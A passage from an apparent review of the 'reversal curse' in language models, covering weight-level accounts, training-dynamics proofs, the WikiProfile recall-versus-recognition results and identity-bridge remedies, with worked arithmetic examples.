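Multiplying W by a vector looks that vector up:

W Tom = Mary (Tomᵀ Tom) = Mary × 1 = Mary

W Mary = Mary (Tomᵀ Mary) = Mary × 0 = 0

The memory returns Mary when given Tom and, because their vectors are orthogonal, nothing when given Mary. It couldn't return Tom even if the vectors overlapped, because its output is always a multiple of Mary. With a slight overlap, W Mary would be a faint copy of Mary.

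The transpose, Wᵀ = Tom Maryᵀ, works in the opposite direction:

Wᵀ Mary = Tom (Maryᵀ Mary) = Tom.

So the matrix contains the information needed for the reverse answer, and anyone who could inspect it could work out that Tom goes with Mary. But a model answering a question runs a forward pass, which multiplies by W and never by Wᵀ. It also can't try every entity as the subject, the way the knowledge-graph models do.

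A memory with more facts in it won't return nothing for Mary. Suppose that Mary's mother is Ann, and that Ann's vector is orthogonal to the other two (which requires a third dimension). The memory is then

W = Mary Tomᵀ + Ann Maryᵀ,

and W Mary = Ann. A model could therefore retrieve a good deal about Mary, including her mother, and still not retrieve her son.

In a real MLP block, a first matrix turns the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function changes its entries, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as the memory W, with the longer vectors as its keys and the outputs as its values. Applying the transpose of W would give a vector of the same kind as the key for Tom, and the model would still have to turn that vector into his name. Meng and colleagues report that the associations they edited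 are directional in this sense, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

Attention blocks can also act as one-way memories. In about 30 percent of the cases where attention produced GPT-2's answer, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) whose weights linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. The strongest links in one head included both "Chicago" to "Illinois" and "Illinois" to "Chicago". These are two different entries in a matrix, and a model that had read about the city and the state in both orders could have learned each entry separately.

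### Why training strengthens only one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that training can produce this kind of one-way memory. Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. The score for Mary after Tom is

Tomᵀ Θ Mary,

which is the bilinear score from the previous section, but with a single matrix Θ for everything the model knows. Each token has a fixed random vector, and with enough dimensions any two of these vectors are nearly orthogonal.

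One step of ordinary next-token training on "Tom" followed by "Mary" changes the matrix as follows:

Θ becomes Θ + η Tom (Mary − m)ᵀ.

Here η is the size of the step, and m is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Apart from m, the added term is the small memory from above with its rows and columns swapped, because the input is now on the left. The two scores change by

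forward: η (Tomᵀ Tom) × (Mary − m)ᵀ Mary

reverse: η (Maryᵀ Tom) × (Mary − m)ᵀ Tom.

The forward change is positive until the model has learned the fact. The reverse change is close to zero because Maryᵀ Tom is close to zero.

The same calculation explains why the model doesn't learn to reverse a pair from other examples, even though the training set in the proof includes many pairs in both orders. A training step on "Ann" followed by "Bob" adds a term that begins with Ann's vector, and this term has almost no effect on what the model predicts after "Mary". Only training on text in which something follows "Mary" can noticeably change those predictions.

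Zhu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. With high probability, at any point in training,

reverse loss ÷ its starting value ≥ (training loss ÷ its starting value)^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a millionth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 87 percent of where it began.

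They prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, a symbol for the relation or its inverse, and a second entity. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in the other direction it never exceeds that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

This second proof relies on the strong assumptions that every entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the final token can't attend to itself. The final token in a question is the relation symbol, so the model's prediction depends on the entity but not the relation. Such a model couldn't have learned what an inverse relation is, whatever its training data.

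An experiment with a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer avoids the last of these limits. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 reversals. The researchers then gave it single entities and recorded its scores for the possible partners. The scores were high for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for the others.

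A symmetric training method could make the model learn both directions of a relation at once. Zhu and colleagues object that it would also teach the model "tall is John" from "John is tall". DistMult has the same weakness because it treats every relation as symmetric.

### Which training texts affect an answer

The proofs and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues use tiny artificial languages. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in models trained on ordinary text. An influence function estimates how much an answer's probability would change if a particular passage appeared once more in the training data, so researchers can estimate which passages support an answer without retraining the model.

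For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. To rule out that such passages were simply more common, the researchers wrote their own sentences about an invented country. When the question was about the first president of the Republic of Astrobia and the answer was "Zorald Pfaff", reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced their influence considerably, to no more than that of the name alone, so the reversed sentences contributed nothing about the relation.

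The same pattern appeared in translation. Passages with English followed by Mandarin had much more influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation than the same passages in the opposite order. In one example from a model with 52 billion parameters, reversing the order lowered the influence from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the reversal failure comes from how a transformer divides work between its layers. The lower layers process the words it has already read, and the upper layers predict the next word. Training mainly changes how the lower layers represent "George Washington" when the name comes first in a sentence, and how the upper layers predict it when the name comes last. The layers don't share weights, so neither change carries over to the other. In their account, the failure is due as much to the model having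 two separate representations of the same person as to a one-way link between two people. Wang and Sun develop this idea further.

Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, so they can miss abilities that develop only when several parts of the model change together. The researchers acknowledge that a model might learn to generalise across word orders in this way.

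### Searching for people by their attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When the training data included five differently worded and ordered versions of each biography, the models answered forward questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" with an average accuracy above 96 percent.

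The reverse questions gave attributes and asked for the name. Some had no unique answer, since many people share a birth date, but the easiest version gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was still close to zero. It stayed there when the researchers added paraphrases, shuffled the sentences, put the full name in every sentence, or mixed the reverse questions into training from the start. Larger models with GPT-2, Llama and Mistral architectures, trained on biographies of up to 50 times as many people, also failed. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name, and then the questions were no longer truly reversed.

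The models learned the facts during their main training, as in the "Latent learning" experiment, so brief finetuning can't explain the failure. But the biographies are much more uniform than real text, where a person's name doesn't always come first.

Word order also mattered within a single fact. Some models that could give a person's full birth date had trouble giving only the year, which came last in the date. Describing a fact as a lookup from Tom to Mary may therefore be too simple. These models seem to have learned something more like a sequence that they had to produce from the beginning.

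Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. This shows how strongly order affects recall of memorised text, but it is weaker evidence about relations between people, because recalling the preceding sentence depends on wording, not meaning.

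### Later evidence and remaining problems

Later work broadly supports the recall steps, but not every detail. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated causal tracing on GPT-J and found a similar structure. They also found a role for early attention, which probably helps the model recognise names made up of several tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen models rely more on attention. This difference affects where the lookup happens but not necessarily its direction, because the matrices in attention blocks can also store one-way links.

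A more serious problem is that tracing identifies which hidden states matter during recall, but doesn't establish that the nearby weights are the only place where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in places other than those where tracing locates it.

The view also has to explain why models can answer some reverse questions. In the test by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name some of the celebrities when given a parent's name. Its training text may have stated these facts in both orders, so that it learned a separate lookup for each.

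A model can also reach a reverse answer through several forward lookups. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a given one if it first wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the text for the new number. This works because the internet has many copies of the Bible with numbers both before and after the verses. A model can therefore answer correctly after written reasoning even if its memory runs in only one direction.

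Results from small models trained on family relations are much harder to explain this way. Kim and colleagues found that some autoregressive models trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, answered more than 98 percent of reverse questions about facts missing from their training data. One-way storage is a common result of next-token training, but the causal mask doesn't make it inevitable, so Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" is too strong. The proofs by Zhu and colleagues cover simpler models without weight decay.

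A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall. If it has stored the fact that Mary is Tom's mother only under Tom, it can still confirm that Tom is Mary's son, because the question contains Tom's name and the model can look up his mother. So a model that can choose Tom from a list but can't name him unprompted may have stored nothing about him under Mary.

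## The view that models know both directions but fail to recall one

The opposite explanation is that training did link Mary to Tom, and the model only has trouble producing his name. People have similar trouble with actors whose names they would recognise at once but can't think of. Calderon and colleagues, the main defenders of this view, summed it up in August 2026 as "The reversal curse is a recall problem." They distinguish recall, producing an answer without outside cues, from recognition, picking it out from alternatives.

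### Choosing from a list

Early evidence for this view came from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They finetuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. They then asked every question both as an open question and as multiple choice with four options.

When the training sentences put the name first, the models scored between 92 and 97 percent on open-ended forward questions and under 4 percent on open-ended reverse questions. With four names to choose from, the same models got 65 to 78 percent of the reverse questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They scored about the same on forward questions in that format.

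Lin and colleagues concluded that the models had learned that the name and the description belong to the same person, but were probably weak at recalling facts backwards.

### Stored facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues wanted to distinguish what commercial models store from what they can recall, without being able to inspect the models' weights. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Love and Money comes first in the article, so the forward question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

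| Questions | What the model gets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on storage | The article's text up to Paterson's name, to continue or to answer a question about | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 forward | A question without the article, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 reverse | A question without the article, in two wordings | Love and Money |
| 4 multiple-choice | The forward and reverse questions again, with four options each | Either |

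Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and an automatic grader marked the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. It counted as having "encoded" a fact if it passed at least one of the two storage questions without reasoning first. It counted as "knowing" the fact only if it passed all four open questions, forward and reverse.

By these definitions, GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98 percent. However, 34 percent of all the facts were ones that GPT-5 had encoded but did not know without reasoning. For Gemini-3-Pro, the share was 26 percent. When the researchers also counted facts that the models knew only with reasoning as known, these shares fell to 12 and 11 percent.

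A model could recall many of these facts in one direction, since a fact counted as unknown if the model failed a single wording. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but didn't know, it failed about half only in reverse and about a quarter only in the forward direction. It failed the rest in both directions, so direction can't fully explain those failures.

The test of whether a fact is "encoded" is also limited to the forward direction. Both storage questions give the model the band and ask for the bassist, so a model that could only get from Love and Money to Paterson would pass them. The figures of 95 and 98 percent therefore show that the models have stored almost all the facts in the forward direction, but not whether they have stored any in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues wrote no storage questions for the reverse direction because the surrounding text often gives the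 answer away.

### Scores on reverse questions

The next table shows how six of the 13 models performed without reasoning. Each percentage is a share of the facts that the model had encoded. To pass a question, a model had to answer both wordings correctly.

| Model | Open, forward | Open, reverse | Multiple-choice, forward | Multiple-choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 95.1 |
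| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemma3-27b | 72.6 | 62.8 | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| Gemma3-1b | 35.4 | 16.0 | 39.9 | 33.4 |

These percentages are shares of the facts each model had encoded, and that number differs a lot between models. GPT-5's 83 and 74 percent correspond to roughly 79 and 71 percent of all the facts, while Gemma3-1b had encoded only 14 percent of the facts.

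All 13 models did worse on open questions in reverse than forward, although the gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash was only 1.5 points. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in reverse than forward. Gemini-3-Flash did about equally well in both directions, and Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemma3-1b were still 2 to 7 points worse in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues tested other explanations for the pattern. It remained when they included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so unfamiliar phrasing alone doesn't explain why reverse questions are harder.

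The 74 percent score and the zero that Berglund and colleagues found for invented people come from tests that measure different things. In WikiProfile, the forward direction is the order used in one Wikipedia article, and GPT-5 may have read the same fact in the opposite order elsewhere. Some reverse questions also contain an extra clue. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about one of them also names its director, Paola Cortellesi, and a model could identify the film from her name. The 74 percent therefore probably overstates how often GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

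The newest models in the test, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models, date from late 2025, and later models may do better. The gap between forward and reverse scores shrank from 8.2 points in Gemini-2.5-Pro to 5.7 in Gemini-3-Pro, but GPT-5.2 had the same gap as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower in both directions.

### Looking up each option

Multiple choice is a flawed test here because the prompt names both Paterson and his band. The options for Paterson's band were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall each band's bassist and choose the band whose bassist is Paterson. It can do this without writing out any steps or having stored anything under Paterson's name.

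The other half of Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that their models worked this way. The same six models had also read about a second group of invented people, with the description first. The table shows the range of their scores in percent.

| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name, then description | Description | 0–4 | 65–78 |
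| Description, then name | Description | 85–94 | 22–31 |
| Description, then name | Name | 5–11 | 24–28 |

The third row is odd because the models did little better than guessing when they had to pick the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" from four names, even though they could usually produce the name when asked an open question. Recalling the name from the description would have worked here too. The models seem to have started from the names instead, and they had never learned to get from these names to the descriptions.

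Lin and colleagues looked for this habit by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description and the options were names, 71 to 97 percent of the facts the models wrote began with a name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". It wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, composed it, and then chose Pendleton.

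The habit was hard to remove through training. The models still scored near chance after 20 passes, instead of three, through the description-first sentences. Adding multiple-choice examples about other invented people improved the scores for those people but not for the original ones.

The models did well only in the multiple-choice rows where a forward lookup from a name would work. If they had stored a link that they could use in both directions, and only had trouble producing answers, they should have done well in all four rows. The experiment shows that a model can score well on reversed multiple-choice questions without being able to use the link in reverse. These were finetuned models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5 may solve such questions differently.

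The WikiProfile results don't rule out forward lookups either. A model that checks each option forwards could still score higher on reverse multiple-choice questions than on open forward questions, as GPT-5 did (90.7 percent versus 83.0 percent), because choosing among four bands requires less knowledge than naming a bassist without any options. A weak association between Love and Money and Paterson could be enough, and a model can eliminate some of the options. Friends Again can't be the answer, for instance, because the question already mentions it as the other members' former band. The forward and reverse versions also have different wrong options, and easier ones in the reverse version may partly explain why nine models did better on it.

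Berglund and colleagues avoid the problem in their comparison of probabilities, because their prompt contained no names from which the model could start a forward lookup. Even a link too weak to produce an answer should have made the correct name somewhat more probable than a random one, but they found no such effect. This is the most direct evidence against the recall view, although it concerns facts that older models learned from brief finetuning.

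### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering helps a great deal with reverse questions. It added 19 points to GPT-5's reverse score, for a total of 93 percent, and 12 points to its forward score, for a total of 95 percent. The gap between the two directions fell from 9 points to 2. (The totals include every fact that GPT-5 got right either with or without reasoning, so they slightly overstate its score with reasoning switched on.)

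GPT-5 had failed 26 percent of the reverse questions, so reasoning recovered 19/26, or about 73 percent, of these failures. The same calculation gives 65 percent for Gemini-3-Pro, 57 percent for GPT-5.2 and 36 percent for GPT-4.1. Calderon and colleagues report an overall recovery rate of 40 to 65 percent for models trained to reason, but they calculate it over all encoded facts for which a model failed at least one of the four open questions. They count a fact as recovered only if the model then passed all four.

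Reasoning also recovered 71 percent of GPT-5's forward failures and 66 percent of Gemini-3-Pro's, close to the rates for their reverse failures. The gap between the two directions narrows mainly because there were more reverse failures to recover. Reasoning seems to help with hard questions generally, and there is little evidence here that it fixes a problem specific to reversal.

Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Their evidence is that reasoning recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts a model has encoded, but only 5 to 20 percent of those it hasn't. They also point out that each question concerns a single fact, so a model that has stored the answer doesn't need a chain of deductions.

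But forward checking would produce the same difference. To find Paterson's band, a model could list Scottish bands from the 1980s and recall the bassist of each. This works only if the model can recall Paterson when given Love and Money, which is what the storage questions test. Even a question about a single fact can take several steps for a model that can look the fact up in only one direction.

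Other work on reasoning fits both explanations. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they could almost never answer without it. Part of the benefit comes from related facts that a model generates while reasoning, and when it makes up false ones, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Those facts could be candidates the model is checking, or they could work like the associations that help a person remember a name.

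Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it knows both directions of a relation but fails to recall one. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but that reinforcement learning can improve this. It also points out that the text that best helps a model recall a fact need not be logical, or even understandable to people.

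### How to test for a hidden reverse link

The general idea that a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it has good causal support. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model on facts in five forms, such as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", and another on the same facts only as statements. Both models then learned new facts, always as statements. They recalled the new facts almost equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed greatly with the other forms. By changing the hidden state just before the answer, the researchers could make a model retrieve a fact it had learned, or prevent it from doing so. The effect carried over to other facts and relations, such as from capitals to currencies.

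In these examples, both prompts give the country and ask for its capital. Direction may be a different kind of obstacle. Jang and colleagues found that practice with different forms transferred to new facts, but practice with reversed facts did not transfer in the "Latent learning" experiment.

A reverse version of their intervention would be a good test. Researchers could work out the change to the hidden state from other families, then apply it when the model reads "Mary's son is". The change would contain no information about Tom, and the prompt wouldn't include his name. If the model then answered "Tom", and also gave the right names for many other families whose facts it had learned in only one order, that would be strong evidence that it had stored a link from Mary to Tom.

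A simpler test would use the questions that a model gets right in multiple choice but wrong when asked openly. Researchers could remove the options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the correct and wrong answers, as Berglund and colleagues did. If the recall view is right, the correct answer will still be more probable than equally common alternatives. If it isn't more probable, the model was probably relying on the names in the list. Most companies don't reveal these probabilities, but anyone can compute them for the Gemma models, whose weights are public.

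## The view that an entity is represented differently as subject and as answer

When a model reads Mary's name as the subject of "Mary's son is", it has to retrieve facts about her. When it completes "Tom's mother is", it has to produce her name as the answer. Wang and Sun suspect that training leaves the model with two unconnected representations of Mary, one for each role. If so, the model can't use what it learned from predicting "Mary" as an answer when it later reads "Mary" as a subject.

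They see this as a case of the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a mind joins separately processed features, such as a ball's colour and shape, into one object. Their hypothesis combines the inconsistency just described with entanglement, which means that learning something about one person also changes how the model represents other people with similar names.

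### One person, two vectors

The inconsistency would arise because, as Grosse and colleagues described, lower layers represent the names that a model reads and upper layers represent the names that it predicts. Next-token training doesn't reward the model for making the two vectors for Mary alike. CP also learns an entity's two vectors independently, a fault that SimplE corrects.

Many language models use the same table of token vectors for reading and answering. But each entry in the table represents a token, so a person whose name takes several tokens, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, has no single entry.

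### How similar names interfere

The arithmetic of a training step shows where entanglement comes from. Let x be the vector that the model computes for one person and y the vector for another. Both depend on the model's weights. The matrix Jₓ lists how much each entry of x changes when each weight changes, and Jᵧ does the same for y. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, a training step of size η changes y by about

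−η Jᵧ Jₓᵀ g.

The second person's vector changes by the correction meant for the first person's vector, multiplied by how much the two vectors depend on the same weights.

Suppose a person's vector is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. A training step on a fact about Mary Smith changes the vectors for "Mary" and "Smith" by −ηg each, so Mary Smith's vector moves by −2ηg. Mary Jones's vector moves by −ηg, half as far, although the fact is unrelated to her. If each woman had her own embedding, Jᵧ Jₓᵀ would be zero and Mary Jones's vector would not move.

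This might damage reverse answers more than forward ones. When a training step disrupts the model's memory of a fact in the training set, the model gets that fact wrong the next time it appears, and training corrects the error. A reverse answer that never appears in the training set doesn't get this direct correction.

### Experiments with entities and names

Wang and Sun first removed both problems by giving every entity its own embedding. The model then did well on reverse questions, with a mean reciprocal rank between about 0.81 and 0.98. A correct answer ranked second or lower scores at most 1/2, so even at 0.81 the right entity ranked first on at least 62 percent of the questions. When the model used surface names instead, its reverse accuracy was 0.0 percent.

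The contrast suggests that transformers can learn to reverse a relation and that something about names interferes. It doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible, because using one embedding per entity removes both. Giving each entity its own token isn't always enough, since Zhu and colleagues mainly used single-token entities and their models still failed.

Wang and Sun targeted the inconsistency with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts a vector for the answer instead of the answer's tokens, and its target is the vector that an encoder produces from the answer. Predicting Mary therefore means predicting something close to what the model computes when it processes her name. This design let the model answer reverse questions even from surface names, without reversed training data or attention to later tokens.

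Performance fell with more layers and when more of the names overlapped. The drop with overlapping names is what the entanglement part of the hypothesis predicts. The effect of depth is harder to interpret, although extra layers may give training more ways to fit the forward facts without lining up the two representations. Memory layers, which store information in a large table and use only a few entries at a time, improved the results further. They help keep the representations of different entities apart, so this improvement also fits the entanglement part of the hypothesis.

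These experiments are good evidence that how a model represents entities can determine whether it learns to reverse facts. They are weaker evidence about why a model like GPT-3 fails, because a JEPA has a different training objective as well as different representations. The successful models also had some help, most obviously those given a ready-made embedding for each entity. Wang and Sun describe achieving binding "with less human scaffolding" as an open challenge.

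### The same problem in two-step questions

More direct evidence comes from failures on two-step questions. A model may have learned that Tom's mother is Mary and that Mary was born in Leeds, yet be unable to say where Tom's mother was born unless it writes down the intermediate step. To answer directly, it must use Mary as the answer to the first lookup and then as the subject of the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that a representation suited to the first role may not suit the second.

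Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this in small GPT-2 models trained on artificial facts. In terms of the example, they took the hidden state from which the model answers "Mary" to "Tom's mother" and inserted it where the model would normally read "Mary" in a question about her birthplace. The model couldn't use this answer state as a subject and failed completely to produce "Leeds".

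*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between layers. Its eight-layer transformer learned every individual fact and could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had computed the intermediate entity by layer 5. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final layer's vector almost perfectly from the layer 5 vector, which suggests that the upper layers had mostly learned to turn an entity into an output rather than retrieve facts about it.

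The researchers then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the same weights processed both the words and the intermediate results. With this change, the model could answer every type of two-step question in the test. A looped model like this would also be a natural way to test the binding hypothesis on reversal.

Lin, Chen and Xu used a simpler remedy, the identity bridge, which adds training examples that map an entity to itself, such as "Mary" followed by "Mary". These examples contain no information about Mary's family or birthplace, but models trained on them could answer some two-step questions without having seen any in training. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified model. Tom's vector would otherwise stay nearly orthogonal to Mary's. The examples make the two vectors similar, so the model can apply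 to Tom what it has learned about Mary's birthplace.

So even with the bridge, a model doesn't always reason through Mary. In their one-layer model, Lin, Chen and Xu found a shortcut that linked Tom directly to Leeds. Standard GPT-2 models behaved similarly, and their hidden states for "Tom's mother" and "Mary" moved close together only with stronger regularisation, such as more weight decay. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has joined the two representations.

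### The identity bridge applied to reversal

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reverse questions in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer that attends equally to the entity and the relation in a question. The score of each possible answer is then, up to a constant factor, the sum of two entries in a matrix W, one from the entity's column and one from the relation's.

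If every child in the data has one mother and every mother one child, the entity columns of W fall into four blocks:

| Possible answer | Question about a child | Question about a mother |
|---|---|---|
| A child | Identity: Tom to Tom | Reverse: Mary to Tom |
| A mother | Forward: Tom to Mary | Identity: Mary to Mary |

Many different matrices would fit the training data. The transformer stores W as the product of two smaller sets of weights, and *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that gradient descent then tends to find solutions with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. It is low when the rows repeat the same few patterns.

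Theorem 3.3 covers training on forward facts alone. Take just two families, in which Tom's mother is Mary and Ben's mother is Ruth. Solving the problem for this case gives the following weights, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions:

| Possible answer | Tom | Ben | Mary | Ruth | "mother" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Mary | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
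| Ruth | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Who is Tom's mother?", the model adds the columns for Tom and "mother". Mary scores 9 and everyone else scores −3, so the model answers correctly. For the reverse question, Ma and colleagues assume that the inverse relation's vector is the negative of the forward one, so the model subtracts the "mother" column from Mary's. Tom and Ben both score 2, while Mary and Ruth score −2. These scores narrow the answer to the two children but don't distinguish between them, because training on forward facts left Mary's column empty.

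Theorem 3.4 adds the identity statements. The reason they help is easiest to see by reducing each block to a single number, the amount by which it favours the right person over the wrong one. Forward facts require only the lower left number to be at least 1, and the cheapest solution sets the other three to zero. Identity statements require both numbers on the diagonal to be at least 1 as well. This leaves a small matrix with the rows (1, x) and (1, 1), where x is the number for the reverse block. For x up to 1, its nuclear norm is

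√(4 + (1 − x)²).

This is about 2.24 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are identical. Leaving the reverse block empty now gives the larger value, so gradient descent fills it in, even though no training example mentions Mary and then Tom.

In the full matrix, x stays below 1 because "Mary's name is Mary" must also score higher than "Mary's name is Tom", which pulls x down. In the two-family case, x is about 0.44. When asked for Mary's child, the model gives Tom a score of 0.86, Ben 0.42, Mary −0.14 and Ruth −1.14. The theorem shows that the correct answer scores highest for any number of pairs, provided the problem has a single best solution. Ma and colleagues also trained the one-layer model on ten pairs. It answered all the reverse questions correctly with the bridge, but stayed at its starting level without it.

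This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhu and colleagues that one-layer transformers fail. Their model had no identity statements in its training data, and it stored the output weights as one matrix instead of a product of two. Huang and colleagues found that merging the two sets of weights this way removes a model's ability to make such inferences.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the inverse relation. Ma and colleagues justify it by the well-known arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen", and they expect pretraining to place "husband" and "wife" in opposite directions. Under this assumption, the model doesn't have to learn the inverse relation separately. If "child" instead had a new vector that training had never changed, the relation would add nothing to the scores. The model would then process "Who is Mary's child?"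 just like "What is Mary's name?" and answer "Mary".

The assumption also rules out symmetric relations such as "spouse of". As in TransE, the vector for such a relation would have to be zero, but zero is already the vector for the identity relation, and the same input can't have both Ann and her spouse as its answer.

### Results with Llama

Ma and colleagues then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model from Meta, on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. One task was about husbands and wives and another about parents and children. In the version that worked, each married couple appeared in three kinds of statement, here without their question-and-answer format:

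- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" The table shows approximate results for the husband-and-wife task.

| Training statements | Length of each name | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward facts only | Mostly two tokens | 0% |
| Forward facts, "The name of Alice is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob" | Mostly two tokens | 0% |
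| The three statements above | One token, such as "34" | Nearly 100% |
| The three statements above | Two tokens, such as "Sophia" | 50% |
| The three statements above | Three tokens, such as "Catalina" | 10% |

Accuracy on the parent-and-child task also rose from zero to about 50 percent. That figure is probably somewhat high, because accuracy varied from 12 to 55 percent with the strength of weight decay, and the researchers used the setting that scored highest on the reverse test for their main experiments. Ma and colleagues had reported 40 percent in an earlier abstract.

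The effect of name length best supports Wang and Sun, who also found that entities with fewer tokens are easier to reverse. A one-token name has the same entry in the token table whether the model reads or writes it. The model has to assemble a longer name from several tokens when reading and produce it one token at a time when answering. But the one-token names in this test were numbers, which may differ from ordinary names in other ways.

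Plain identity statements are the biggest problem for the theory. They were enough in the one-layer model but didn't help in Llama. Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that pretrained models may already have an implicit identity bridge before finetuning, since they can repeat a name on request. If so, "The name of Alice is Alice" teaches them nothing new, and an identity bridge by itself can't be what they lack.

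Llama also learned a shortcut, which was to repeat the name in the question. Within a few training steps, it answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" nearly every time. With the three statements above, this error fell to about 10 percent in the first 200 steps and then slowly grew again. With the plain identity statements, it reached about 60 percent. The one-layer model would make the same mistake if it had no useful vector for the inverse relation, but Llama's error could equally come from practice at copying names.

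### Does the reworded statement give the answer away?

The successful training data contains the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." This doesn't say who Alice's husband is, and someone who had never heard of Bob could write it about any married woman called Alice. The model still has to learn that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are the same man.

As training data, though, the reworded sentence is much closer to the reverse fact than "The name of Alice is Alice". It teaches the model to produce "Alice" after a question about the wife of Bob, who is described in another way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* finds that models trained by masking reverse facts correctly only if their training includes examples in which the original subject is the word to predict. Both kinds of identity statement provide such examples, but only the reworded one also includes the inverse relation.

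Ma and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to a task that Huang and colleagues call out-of-context reasoning. In that task, a model learns that some people live in Paris and speak French. It then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, and infers that he speaks French. In the reversal version, the entity "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice. The entity "Bob" also has the name Bob, so the model infers that his wife is Alice.

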